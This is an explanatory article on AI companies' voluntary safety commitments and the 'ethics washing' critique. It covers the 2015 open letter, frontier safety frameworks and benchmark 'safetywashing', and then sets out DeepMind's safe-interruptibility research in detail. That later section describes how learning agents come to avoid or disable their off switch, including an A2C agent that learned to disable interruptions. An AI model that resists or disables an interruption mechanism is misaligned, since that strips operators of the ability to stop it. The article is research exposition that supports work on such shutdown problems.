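# AI developers' published safety commitments and their critics

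## What AI safety commitments are and why critics call them reputational cover

An AI safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to do something, or not to do something, for the sake of safety. A developer may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to let outsiders inspect its work, or to stop development if it cannot make a system secure. The dangers range from criminals using a model to break into computers to people losing control of very capable systems. Most of these commitments are voluntary, meaning no law required them when the developer made them, though a law or contract can make them binding later.

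Critics commonly complain that such statements serve as reputational cover. They say a company publishes a principle or promise, wins trust that its conduct has not earned, and then builds what it was going to build anyway. People make this complaint about documents that have little in common, including some that promise nothing, so it helps to sort the documents before judging the complaint.

### Six kinds of statement

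The least demanding kind of commitment is a recommendation. In January 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced that leading researchers from industry and universities had signed a call for work on making AI robust as well as capable. The signatories of the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), include Elon Musk, Yann LeCun of Facebook and the founders of DeepMind. They recommended more research but did not commit to anything themselves, so a signatory who did no safety work afterwards would not have broken a commitment.

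A research result binds people even less. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, examines how to design programs that learn from reward so that they don't learn to avoid the human who presses the "big red button" to stop them. Newspapers in 2016 described the paper as Google's button for stopping dangerous AI, but a proof that engineers could build a certain kind of agent doesn't oblige anyone to build one.

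The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed the 2015 letter, proposed three design principles for machines in a 2019 book. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates them: a machine should aim only at satisfying human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. If these principles bind anything, they bind the machine, and only when an engineer chooses to design it that way.

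In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise has a trigger, a stated condition under which the company must act. OpenAI suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI wrote the clause, is the only party with a duty under it, and decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and close to AGI. Chief executive Sam Altman published new principles in April 2026, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as a rewriting of the company's principles, though the old clause was still on OpenAI's website that August.

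Release rules affect daily engineering more directly. The industry calls them frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable current models. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists four: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Each names dangerous abilities a model might have and the safeguards the company must put in place if the model has them. Each company writes its own rules and judges its own compliance. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish such rules and follow them, so the frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, but the companies still decide what goes in them.

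Finally, developers make pledges to governments. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would keep and follow their frameworks. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories agreed to internal controls on their models, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress, but that nobody announced any means of enforcement. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

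Strictly speaking, only the Charter, the release rules and the pledges to governments are commitments, because they are the only documents in which a developer states what it will do. Nobody can break a recommendation or a theorem, so a critic who wants to fault the signatories of the 2015 letter has to argue something else, perhaps that signing earned them trust, or that they later did the opposite of what they had urged everyone to do.

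### Where the words come from

Critics borrowed their vocabulary from environmental campaigning. The biologist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake while saving on laundry. "Ethics washing" appeared about thirty years later. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) is usually cited for the term, but credits it in a footnote to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018.

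Wagner criticized governments as much as companies. Politicians who could not agree on regulation were turning to "ethics" as the easier option, which Wagner called the new industry self-regulation. In one of the essay's examples, a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly told a conference audience how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Wagner did not dismiss all ethical commitments, and the essay gives minimum conditions for taking one seriously: regular involvement of outsiders, independent oversight, openly stated reasons for decisions, a stable and justified list of standards, no substitution of ethics for legal rights, and a clear account of what happens when the commitment and the law conflict. These conditions are still useful for assessing a document. OpenAI's Charter, for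 instance, provides for no outside body to oversee the promise to stop competing.

The term reached a wider public through Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, 23 of the group's 52 experts came from companies, and industry members successfully pushed to remove the expression "red lines" from the guidelines. When the Commission released the text in April 2019, Metzinger attacked it in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. Haggstrom's *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) quotes his central charge, that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". Extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* include his harsher claim that the talk of trustworthy AI used ethics debates as "elegant public decorations"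 for an investment strategy. Metzinger also called the guidelines the best in the world in the *Tagesspiegel* article, though people who quote the attack tend to omit this. In the Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he extended the charge to universities, warning that technology firms were paying for academic research to look active and stall real rules.

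By the end of that year, the critics had drawn criticism themselves. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that companies were using ethics as a façade but thought that critics, having seen ethics boards misused, had begun to wrongly dismiss all moral philosophy as a mere communications strategy.

"Safetywashing" has a separate and less certain origin. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 July, proposed the word for people who misleadingly present themselves or their projects as better for AI safety than they are. One reader replied that people in AI ethics had been using it in conversation in 2018, so Scholl's post may be the first written definition rather than the first use. A later post, *Beware safety-washing*, was drafted before its author noticed Scholl's, which suggests that the word was easy to reinvent. *Safetywashing*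 (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) then brought it into academic research.

A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* argued that safety-washing is harder to identify than greenwashing. Anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. This seems right about broad claims to be working on safety. It applies much less to a specific pledge, because a critic can compare the text with a record of what the company did without needing a theory of safety.

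### The objection as an argument

Critics seldom set the objection out in steps. It can be put like this:

1. A safety statement wins a developer trust among officials, customers, investors or possible recruits.
2. The statement does not change what the developer builds, or how carefully, when safety and commercial interest conflict.
3. People who trust the developer put less pressure on it. Officials leave it to police itself, and researchers who would have stayed away take the job.
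4. So the statement leaves the danger where it was and removes some of the pressure that might have reduced it.

Hardly anyone disputes that safety statements win trust. Whether they change conduct has to be checked for each pledge. The claim that pledges reduce pressure on developers is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing what officials and recruits would have done if the developer had made no pledge. Critics need this claim to conclude that a pledge is worse than silence. Without it, they have shown only that the pledge does not change conduct.

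Critics also mean quite different things by the objection, and the differences show up in what each version would lead an observer to expect.

The bluntest version of the criticism is that the company never meant to keep its pledge. If so, one should find no staff, budget or procedure behind the pledge, breaches even where keeping it would have been easy, and lobbying against any law that would make it compulsory. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list by the campaign group ControlAI, offers evidence of such lobbying. It contrasts a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for governments to create testing and auditing regimes with Anthropic's lobbying against a Californian proposal for testing and auditing. That is suggestive, but a company can want audits and honestly think a particular bill is bad. The list is also old, dating from when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was Anthropic's new model. *What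 AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was backing a bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Support for a binding rule does not fit well with the idea that a company never meant to keep its pledge, unless the company expects the bill to fail. Internal documents would be better evidence of a company's intentions than its lobbying for or against a bill.

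Other critics accept that the company was sincere but argue that its pledge gives way under competition. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024. Gallagher quotes their view that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and suppliers who pay for enormous training runs will not accept promises that reduce returns. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's policy, later described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the abilities that would trigger it, but did not think Anthropic had in fact made unreasonable calls. If these critics are right, the company should have real staff and real procedures, and should keep its pledge while doing so requires little sacrifice. When the trigger comes near or a rival pulls ahead, close judgements should start to favour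 what is convenient for the company, which may well revise the pledge openly and cite competition. Pledges that cover all the rivals should last longer than a pledge by one firm.

Economists have studied how far competition wears down good intentions in markets in general. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) argue on theoretical grounds that intense competition does not crowd out ethics that judges acts by their consequences, except that it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and of non-profits. This exception is awkward for AI because OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Gallagher describes Anthropic as the developer with the strongest reputation for safety.

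In Wagner and Metzinger's version of the criticism, companies offer pledges so that legislators will delay regulation. This can be true even of a pledge that a company keeps in full, if the law it displaced would have required more. If the criticism is right, pledges should cluster when legislation threatens, officials should cite them as a reason to wait, and signatories should resist turning them into law. The September 2026 accord fits in part. Duball describes it as a stopgap to federal legislation, and President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". But Trump already opposed such legislation and Congress was already at an impasse, so it is unclear whether the accord delayed anything. Timing is also weak evidence, because a frightening incident can prompt both bills and pledges in the same month. Some people think any delay is good because they expect a bad law. *The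 Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as charting a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

The last version of the criticism is that safety pledges speed up the AI development they warn about, because they attract worried researchers and reputation-conscious investors whose work and money go into more capable models. OpenAI gives part of this reasoning in its Charter, where it states that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. ControlAI makes a similar point about Anthropic, which by the group's account said that it would not advance the state of the art and then advertised Claude 3.5 Sonnet as raising the industry's bar for intelligence. If this version is right, recruits should name the pledges among their reasons for joining,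 some should leave when the company weakens them, and the companies with the strongest pledges should be among those with the most capable models. But the last of these would also be expected if careful companies simply do good work. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing where the staff and money would otherwise have gone, which might have been to a less careful rival.

### When a pledge carries information

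The disagreement is partly about whether signing a safety commitment should change what outsiders believe about a company.

A careless firm, meaning one that does not intend to do the safety work, can still gain by signing a safety commitment. If the trust that comes with signing is worth 10 to the firm, being caught breaking the pledge would lose it 20, and the chance of being caught is 20%, then its expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4. Its expected net gain is 6, so it signs. A careful firm also signs, since it would do the work anyway. Because both kinds of firm sign, an outsider who thought beforehand that half of all firms were careful has no reason to change that estimate on seeing a signature.

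If the chance of being caught rises to 60%, the expected penalty becomes 0.6 × 20 = 12, which is more than the trust is worth, so the careless firm does not sign. Only careful firms sign, so a signature identifies them. In general, a careless firm will sign whenever the chance of being caught is smaller than the value of the trust divided by the penalty, which is 50% in this example.

Outsiders should place little trust in a commitment that every firm signs, but their skepticism may not stop careless firms from signing. Suppose trust is worth 10 to a firm when outsiders are certain it is careful, and proportionately less when they are unsure. If every firm signs and half are careful, a signature is worth 5. With a 20% chance of being caught, a careless firm's expected loss is 4, so it still signs, now mainly because refusing would reveal that it is careless. With a 40% chance, the expected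 loss is 8, and in equilibrium one careless firm in four signs. A signature is then some evidence of care but not proof, since the probability that a signer is careful rises from 50% to 80%. The trust it earns is worth 8, equal to the expected loss.

The chance of being caught depends on a commitment's wording as well as on inspection. Nobody can catch a company breaking a promise to take safety seriously, and a trigger that the company interprets for itself is only a little better. The size of the penalty matters just as much as the chance of being caught. Even if an evaluator finds every breach, the penalty stays close to zero if the evaluator can do nothing about it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including ways of telling outsiders about failed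 checks and a duty to fix what the checks find.

The example also assumes that a firm is either careful or careless and stays that way, which critics who blame competition deny. Suppose a firm signs in good faith, but two years later a rival's progress means that keeping the pledge would cost it 30 in lost business. Breaking the pledge would cost it 20, even if it is sure to be caught. The firm will then keep its word only if it values safety at more than 10. Its signature was good evidence of what it intended at the time, but much weaker evidence of what it would do later.

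### What defenders reply

Defenders of published commitments reply, among other things, that a public text gives other people something to hold a company to, whether or not the company is sincere. Staff can quote it in an internal argument, journalists can compare it with what happened, and legislators can copy it into a bill. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, for example, quoted OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation, its Charter and its president to argue that the founders had set up a non-profit with a legally enforceable duty to put the public before investors. The Midas Project, the watchdog for which Gallagher writes, keeps a public record of changes to developers' safety policies and breaches of them, and ControlAI has a list of broken promises. Both depend on developers having made public commitments.

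The strength of this reply depends on how much power outsiders have to hold a company to its commitments. Articles of Incorporation are legal documents that a court can read. The usual penalty for breaking a charter or a framework is embarrassment, and the company can rewrite the text when it becomes uncomfortable. Still, the rewrite is public, so people can date and criticise it, whereas a company that never published a rule can relax its practice without anyone noticing.

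Another reply is that norms spread. Once one developer publishes rules, its rivals have to explain why they have none, and eventually a respectable company is expected to have them. The frameworks of the four developers that Gallagher discusses share a common structure, and Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which found that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg similarly defended the September 2026 accord, telling reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

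The format of the frameworks may spread more than their substance. The same report found that their effectiveness remained uncertain, and Gallagher expects self-written rules to converge on the weakest version. Weak norms can spread as easily as strict ones. If the developer with the strictest rule drops it, the others no longer look bad by comparison.

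## The 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the 2015 letter after holding a private conference in Puerto Rico. The first two of the letter's four paragraphs describe recent progress in AI and its potential benefits. In the third, the signatories recommend more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The fourth repeats that such research is important and can start now.

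The signatories set no limit on the pace of development, no deadline and no amount of funding. They signed as individuals, so no company was a party to the letter. They welcomed the commercial race, describing in the second paragraph a "virtuous cycle" in which small improvements in AI are worth large sums, which attracts more investment.

The letter dates from January 2015, although the Future of Life Institute's web page for it now shows 28 October 2015, next to a count of 11,251 signatures. Galef announced the letter on 11 January 2015. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, has the same date and reports just over 70 signatories.

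### The attached research agenda

A research priorities document that the Future of Life Institute attached to the letter gives the details. Its authors were Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the letter, devotes half its length to problems that were already apparent, including unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It lists four problems for computer scientists: verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (making sure the specification is the right one), security against attackers, and control by humans once the system is running. It explains the first two using the form of a verification theorem, "if the environment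 satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a perfect proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ was a bad requirement. In the paper's example of a bad requirement, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible empties its container and cleans up the same dirt again and again.

The other half of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" applies the same four headings to future systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. A system that picks the best actions for finishing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, so the paper calls for research on systems that don't resist it. DeepMind's "big red button" paper addressed this problem a year later. "Research Priorities" also suggests that machines could infer what people value by watching them, an idea that Russell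 later developed into three design principles. It doesn't claim that systems this capable are near, but argues that a non-negligible chance of them justifies a modest investment in research, just as people insure their homes against fires they don't expect.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark close by rejecting the label "anti-AI", which people had applied to their agenda. In 2015, then, they felt they had to answer a complaint close to the opposite of the one critics make now. They also list what makes a good AI policy as a research topic, and suggest enforceability and "verifiability of compliance" as possible criteria.

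### What the signatories went on to build

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI and sold it to Google a year before they signed the letter. Hassabis and Legg stayed while the lab built AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players; AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; and Google's Gemini models. Suleyman left, co-founded the chatbot company Inflection AI and then took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI products.

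Elon Musk signed the letter as head of SpaceX and Tesla, and Ilya Sutskever signed as a researcher at Google. Eleven months later they were among the founders of OpenAI, which made its own safety promises. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist while it developed ChatGPT, and he started another company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023. Another signatory, Jensen Huang, runs Nvidia, whose chips most of the industry uses to train its models. He probably signed later than the others, since he is on the Future of Life Institute's web page but not in the list of earliest signatories that the institute published in *AI Magazine*.

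### What the money paid for

Musk gave $10 million within days of the letter. CSER (2015) reported the gift on 15 January and expected most of it to fund technical research. Musk cited the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*). The gift is the letter's best-documented effect, although Musk was already an adviser to CSER and had attended the conference, so he might have given the money anyway. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

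Nearly 300 applicants asked the Future of Life Institute for a total of $105 million, and it chose 37. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the total awarded at $7.1 million, while its current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts it at $6.5 million. The 37 grants listed in the annual report add up to $6.7 million. By far the largest, $1.5 million, was for a research centre on AI strategy under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Russell received $342,727 for work on aligning machines with human values. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 for systems that detect when a task is beyond their abilities, and Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, received $136,918 for a study of human control over weapons. Half of the grants were for $125,000 or less.

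At least 17 of the 37 lead recipients were early signatories of the letter, so they had in effect petitioned for their own funding. But the field was tiny, and the Future of Life Institute promised confidential review by outside experts. The eligibility rules matter more to the critics' case, because the institute's call for proposals limited the grants to academic and other non-profit institutions. The programme therefore placed no conditions on how any company did its engineering.

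Some of the grant recipients later joined AI companies. Paul Christiano, a Berkeley graduate student who received $50,000, and Long Ouyang, who received $99,750, both went on to work at OpenAI, where they helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Christiano had wanted a way to make machines pursue what people intend, and the technique also made ChatGPT a much better product. The 2015 grants funded other projects, so the institute is not responsible for the technique, but the example shows how hard it can be to separate safety work from work that speeds AI up.

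### Did signing give them cover?

Critics say the letter let people endorse safety while they accelerated AI. The description is accurate, since all six went on to build frontier systems or supply the hardware for them. But they did not hide this, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both the institute and CSER, compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is to "maximize acceleration" and steering comes after. Readers of the letter had no reason to expect the signatories to slow down.

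They also saw no hurry. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, told the institute's readers that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and that "we need that time". This was a fair reason to ask only for research in 2015, but a much weaker one by 2023.

The letter could have worked as cover only if it also relieved pressure on the signatories, and they faced very little in January 2015. No legislature was close to restricting general AI research, and DeepMind had been pursuing general AI for years without such a letter. The charge is stronger if the letter helped draw talent and money into OpenAI, but nobody knows what Musk, Sutskever and their recruits would have done without it.

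Defenders reply that the signatories asked for research, got some, and made the subject respectable. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the conference, thought it attracted prominent people with no previous interest in AI safety and led many of them to take the issue more seriously. Open Philanthropy later funded the programme, so it is not a neutral source, but the list of signatories is consistent with its account. A young researcher who wanted to work on AI safety in 2016 could point to the signatures of Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and the president of the main American AI society.

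### How much AI research is about safety

If the letter led to more safety research by making the subject respectable, it took years to do so. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) found that safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019, or nine papers, four years after the letter. The share reached 8.3% in 2026, or 999 papers, with one of the three conferences still to come. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted papers at ten conferences and found that the share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Both counts used language models to sort papers by title and abstract, and both show the steepest growth between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had drawn attention to the subject. The letter's influence is hard to see in these figures. The Future of Life Institute appears as a funder in only eight of the 2,328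 safety papers in the first count, against 120 for Open Philanthropy.

The share also depends heavily on the total used for comparison. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at about 2% of all AI research between 2018 and 2023, even on a very broad definition of safety. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the 2,328 papers and OpenAI researchers to 74, so the signatories' companies did some of the research that the letter called for. But papers are a poor guide to what companies spend, and few companies disclose what fraction of their effort goes to this research. Anthropic is an exception, having estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

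### Whether "safety" research measures safety

A growing number of safety papers is beneficial only if the work makes AI safer than it would otherwise have been. In 2024 Ren and colleagues tested part of this condition by asking whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to report progress, measure anything beyond how capable a model is.

The researchers first gave each model a single capability score. They put the results of *m* models on *b* ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning in an *m* × *b* table *B*, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, PC₁, the direction along which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. For the 26 chat models in the study, PC₁ accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score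 on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
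| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

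Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 67.5% on average, so the benchmarks at the top of the table are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Ren and colleagues put around half of the safety benchmarks in this group. A company can raise its score on them by training a bigger model and then report the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for doing something like this with one part of a bias benchmark. That part correlates with capability at 76.8%, and the benchmark's designers meant it as a reading-comprehension check.

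Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet been through the training that turns them into assistants, and found that TruthfulQA still correlated with capability at 69.7%. This is evidence against the objection that the correlation could reflect real safety work, since the richest companies build the biggest models and can also afford the most safety training. A better objection is that a property can matter for safety and also improve with capability. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that researchers should spend their time on the problems that bigger models won't solve.

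The correlations are out of date, since the strongest models in the study are from early 2024. The worry remains, because Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers still rely on automated metrics. But the people who count safety papers have become stricter, and both 2026 conference counts put general reliability in a separate category from safety. Silva and Oduro argue that the field defines safety too narrowly. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, and only 28 of 2,182 deal mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva and Oduro also classify most work on social bias as ethics, although bias benchmarks were among those that did well on Ren and colleagues' test.

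### Later letters asked for more

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which now also grades AI companies on safety, published a letter that, unlike the 2015 one, made a demand. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No leading developer paused. Of the six company figures from 2015, only Musk signed, and he had incorporated xAI earlier that month. This is a far better example of reputational cover than the 2015 letter, because Musk was asking others to pause work he was about to begin himself.

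The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence went further than the 2015 letter, calling for a ban on developing AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute counts 134,015 signatories. Russell, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak signed both documents. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the 2025 statement.

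## DeepMind's big red button paper

The research agenda attached to the 2015 letter called for work on systems that don't resist their operators switching them off. Orseau and Armstrong's "Safely Interruptible Agents", which they presented at a peer-reviewed AI conference in June 2016, deals with part of that problem. It contains definitions and theorems about how interruptions change what a program learns, and doesn't describe a switch that anyone had built.

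### Why an agent might learn to avoid its off switch

In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The simplest methods keep a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each situation.

Orseau and Armstrong ask what happens when a person interrupts an agent that is still learning from rewards. If each interruption reduces the agent's reward, it learns to place less value on whatever it was doing beforehand and drifts towards behaviour that people interrupt less. It may avoid certain places or, if it can, disable the button. This can happen even if the agent doesn't understand what a button is. The agent can also become biased towards seeking interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have chosen the right rewards for the task, so they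 consider only the distortion caused by the interruptions.

One obvious remedy, deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Armstrong had suggested in 2015 giving the agent a compensating reward for each interruption. The 2016 method temporarily replaces the agent's actions, without changing its rewards or observations, so that in its records the agent seems to have chosen the replacement actions itself.

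### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function, I(h), takes the history h of everything the agent has done and observed, and gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt now. It might give 1 when an operator sends a signal by remote control, or when a sensor detects that a robot is about to go over a cliff. Next, θₜ is the probability that a requested interruption takes effect at time t. Finally, the interruption policy, π_INT, chooses the agent's actions during the interruption, in place of its ordinary policy π. It might make the robot step back from the cliff or stand still. The agent therefore takes action a with probability

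θₜ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h).

Orseau and Armstrong let θₜ, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption at step t, start below 1 and rise towards it, because an agent that always obeys may never find out what lies beyond the point where people stop it. Their proofs allow, for example, θₜ = 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of requests after a million steps and about 5% after a billion. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows the agent's exploration. These schedules cover the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, so a real system could probably use a button that becomes reliable sooner.

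The paper defines safe interruptibility by comparing the agent's policy π with the best possible policy, given the history the interrupted agent has actually experienced and assuming that no more interruptions occur. V*ₜ is the best policy's expected future reward from that point, and Vₜ is that of π. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some schedule of θₜ rising to 1 under which V*ₜ − Vₜ shrinks to zero. A weaker version requires only that the average of this gap over time shrink to zero.

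The definition is about what the agent has learned and has little to do with whether it stops. The override stops the agent by replacing whatever action it would otherwise have taken.

### The robot at the warehouse door

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more, so the robot gets a larger reward for it. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it back in.

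In a simplified version, sorting earns 0.6. If the robot goes to the door instead, it can work outside and earn 1.0, or turn back and earn 0. On rainy days the operator forces it to turn back. Suppose each trip ends there, the override now always works, and the robot has already learned what the two actions at the door are worth.

Sarsa, a standard learning method, updates its estimate for going to the door using the action that the robot actually takes next:

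new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × value of the action taken at the door.

Here α is the learning rate, say 0.1. If the estimate is 0.9, a dry day raises it to 0.91 and a rainy day lowers it to 0.81. The losses outweigh the gains until the estimate reaches about 0.5, the average of 1.0 and 0. That is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

Q-learning, another standard method, uses the value of the best action available at the door, whether or not the robot took it. The best action is worth 1.0 on rainy days too, so the estimate rises to 1.0 and the robot keeps going to the door.

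The Q-learning robot therefore earns less, averaging 0.5 a trip because the operator still turns it back half the time, while the Sarsa robot earns 0.6 by sorting. The designers accept this loss because they want a robot that learns the job they gave it and doesn't adapt to their interventions.

### What Orseau and Armstrong proved

The same trade-off holds in general. A policy that is optimal for the task without interruptions is safely interruptible, but one that maximizes reward given the interruptions may not be. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a counterexample in which the second kind of policy's value stays at 1.8 in the long run, although 2 is achievable.

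They then prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, even in the weaker sense. Sarsa needs only a small change, which is to update its estimates using an action drawn from its own uninterrupted policy instead of the action the operator forced on it. In the warehouse, this modified Sarsa ends up valuing the door at 1.0, as Q-learning does.

The positive results for Q-learning and modified Sarsa rest on several assumptions:

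- The number of possible situations is finite, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The learning rate shrinks over time, but not so fast that learning stalls.
- The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, while its random exploration fades away.

A robot that can destroy itself by falling off a cliff violates the first assumption, because it can't recover from the fall. The theorems also apply only in the limit of infinite learning, so they don't bound how biased the agent might be after a week.

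The last theorem covers a much larger class of environments, including ones where mistakes are permanent. It concerns an ideal agent that finds the first world consistent with its experience in a list of every deterministic world a computer could simulate, then acts optimally for that world, with occasional bursts of random exploration. Nobody could run such an agent, because the calculation is impossible even in principle. Orseau and Armstrong proved that the agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense, but they had to make it explore more often than its original designers intended. Without that change, the proof would have needed a button that still failed about 38% of the time after a million steps.

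Orseau and Armstrong offer this theorem as a counterexample to the well-known worry that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward, which they trace to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. The theorem shows that an agent can be extremely capable without learning to resist interruption. But the proof treats the override as part of the agent rather than part of the world the agent models, whereas a real button is a physical object that a capable machine could notice.

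### Tests in a toy warehouse

DeepMind continued this work with *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced small test environments for eight safety problems, including safe interruptibility. The co-authors included Orseau and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

In the interruption test, an agent crosses a grid representing a warehouse. It loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. It must pass through a cell that freezes it half the time, and a frozen agent keeps losing points until the episode ends after 100 steps. It can take a longer route to step on a button that disables the freezing. An agent that ignores the button averages less than −25, since half its episodes end at −100 and the rest earn less than 50. An agent that only maximizes reward should therefore press it.

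Leike and colleagues trained two learning systems on this grid for a million steps each. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to disable the interruptions. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, was indifferent to them, as Orseau and Armstrong's theorems predicted.

Rainbow passed only after Leike and colleagues changed a detail of their code so that the agent learned from the action the override forced on it, not the one it had proposed. The same detail matters in the warehouse example. If the robot's log recorded "work outside" on days when the operator led it back in, the value of working outside would fall to 0.5, and Q-learning would keep the robot indoors too. An engineer could therefore choose a safely interruptible algorithm and still lose safe interruptibility through a logging error.

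### From theorem to kill switch
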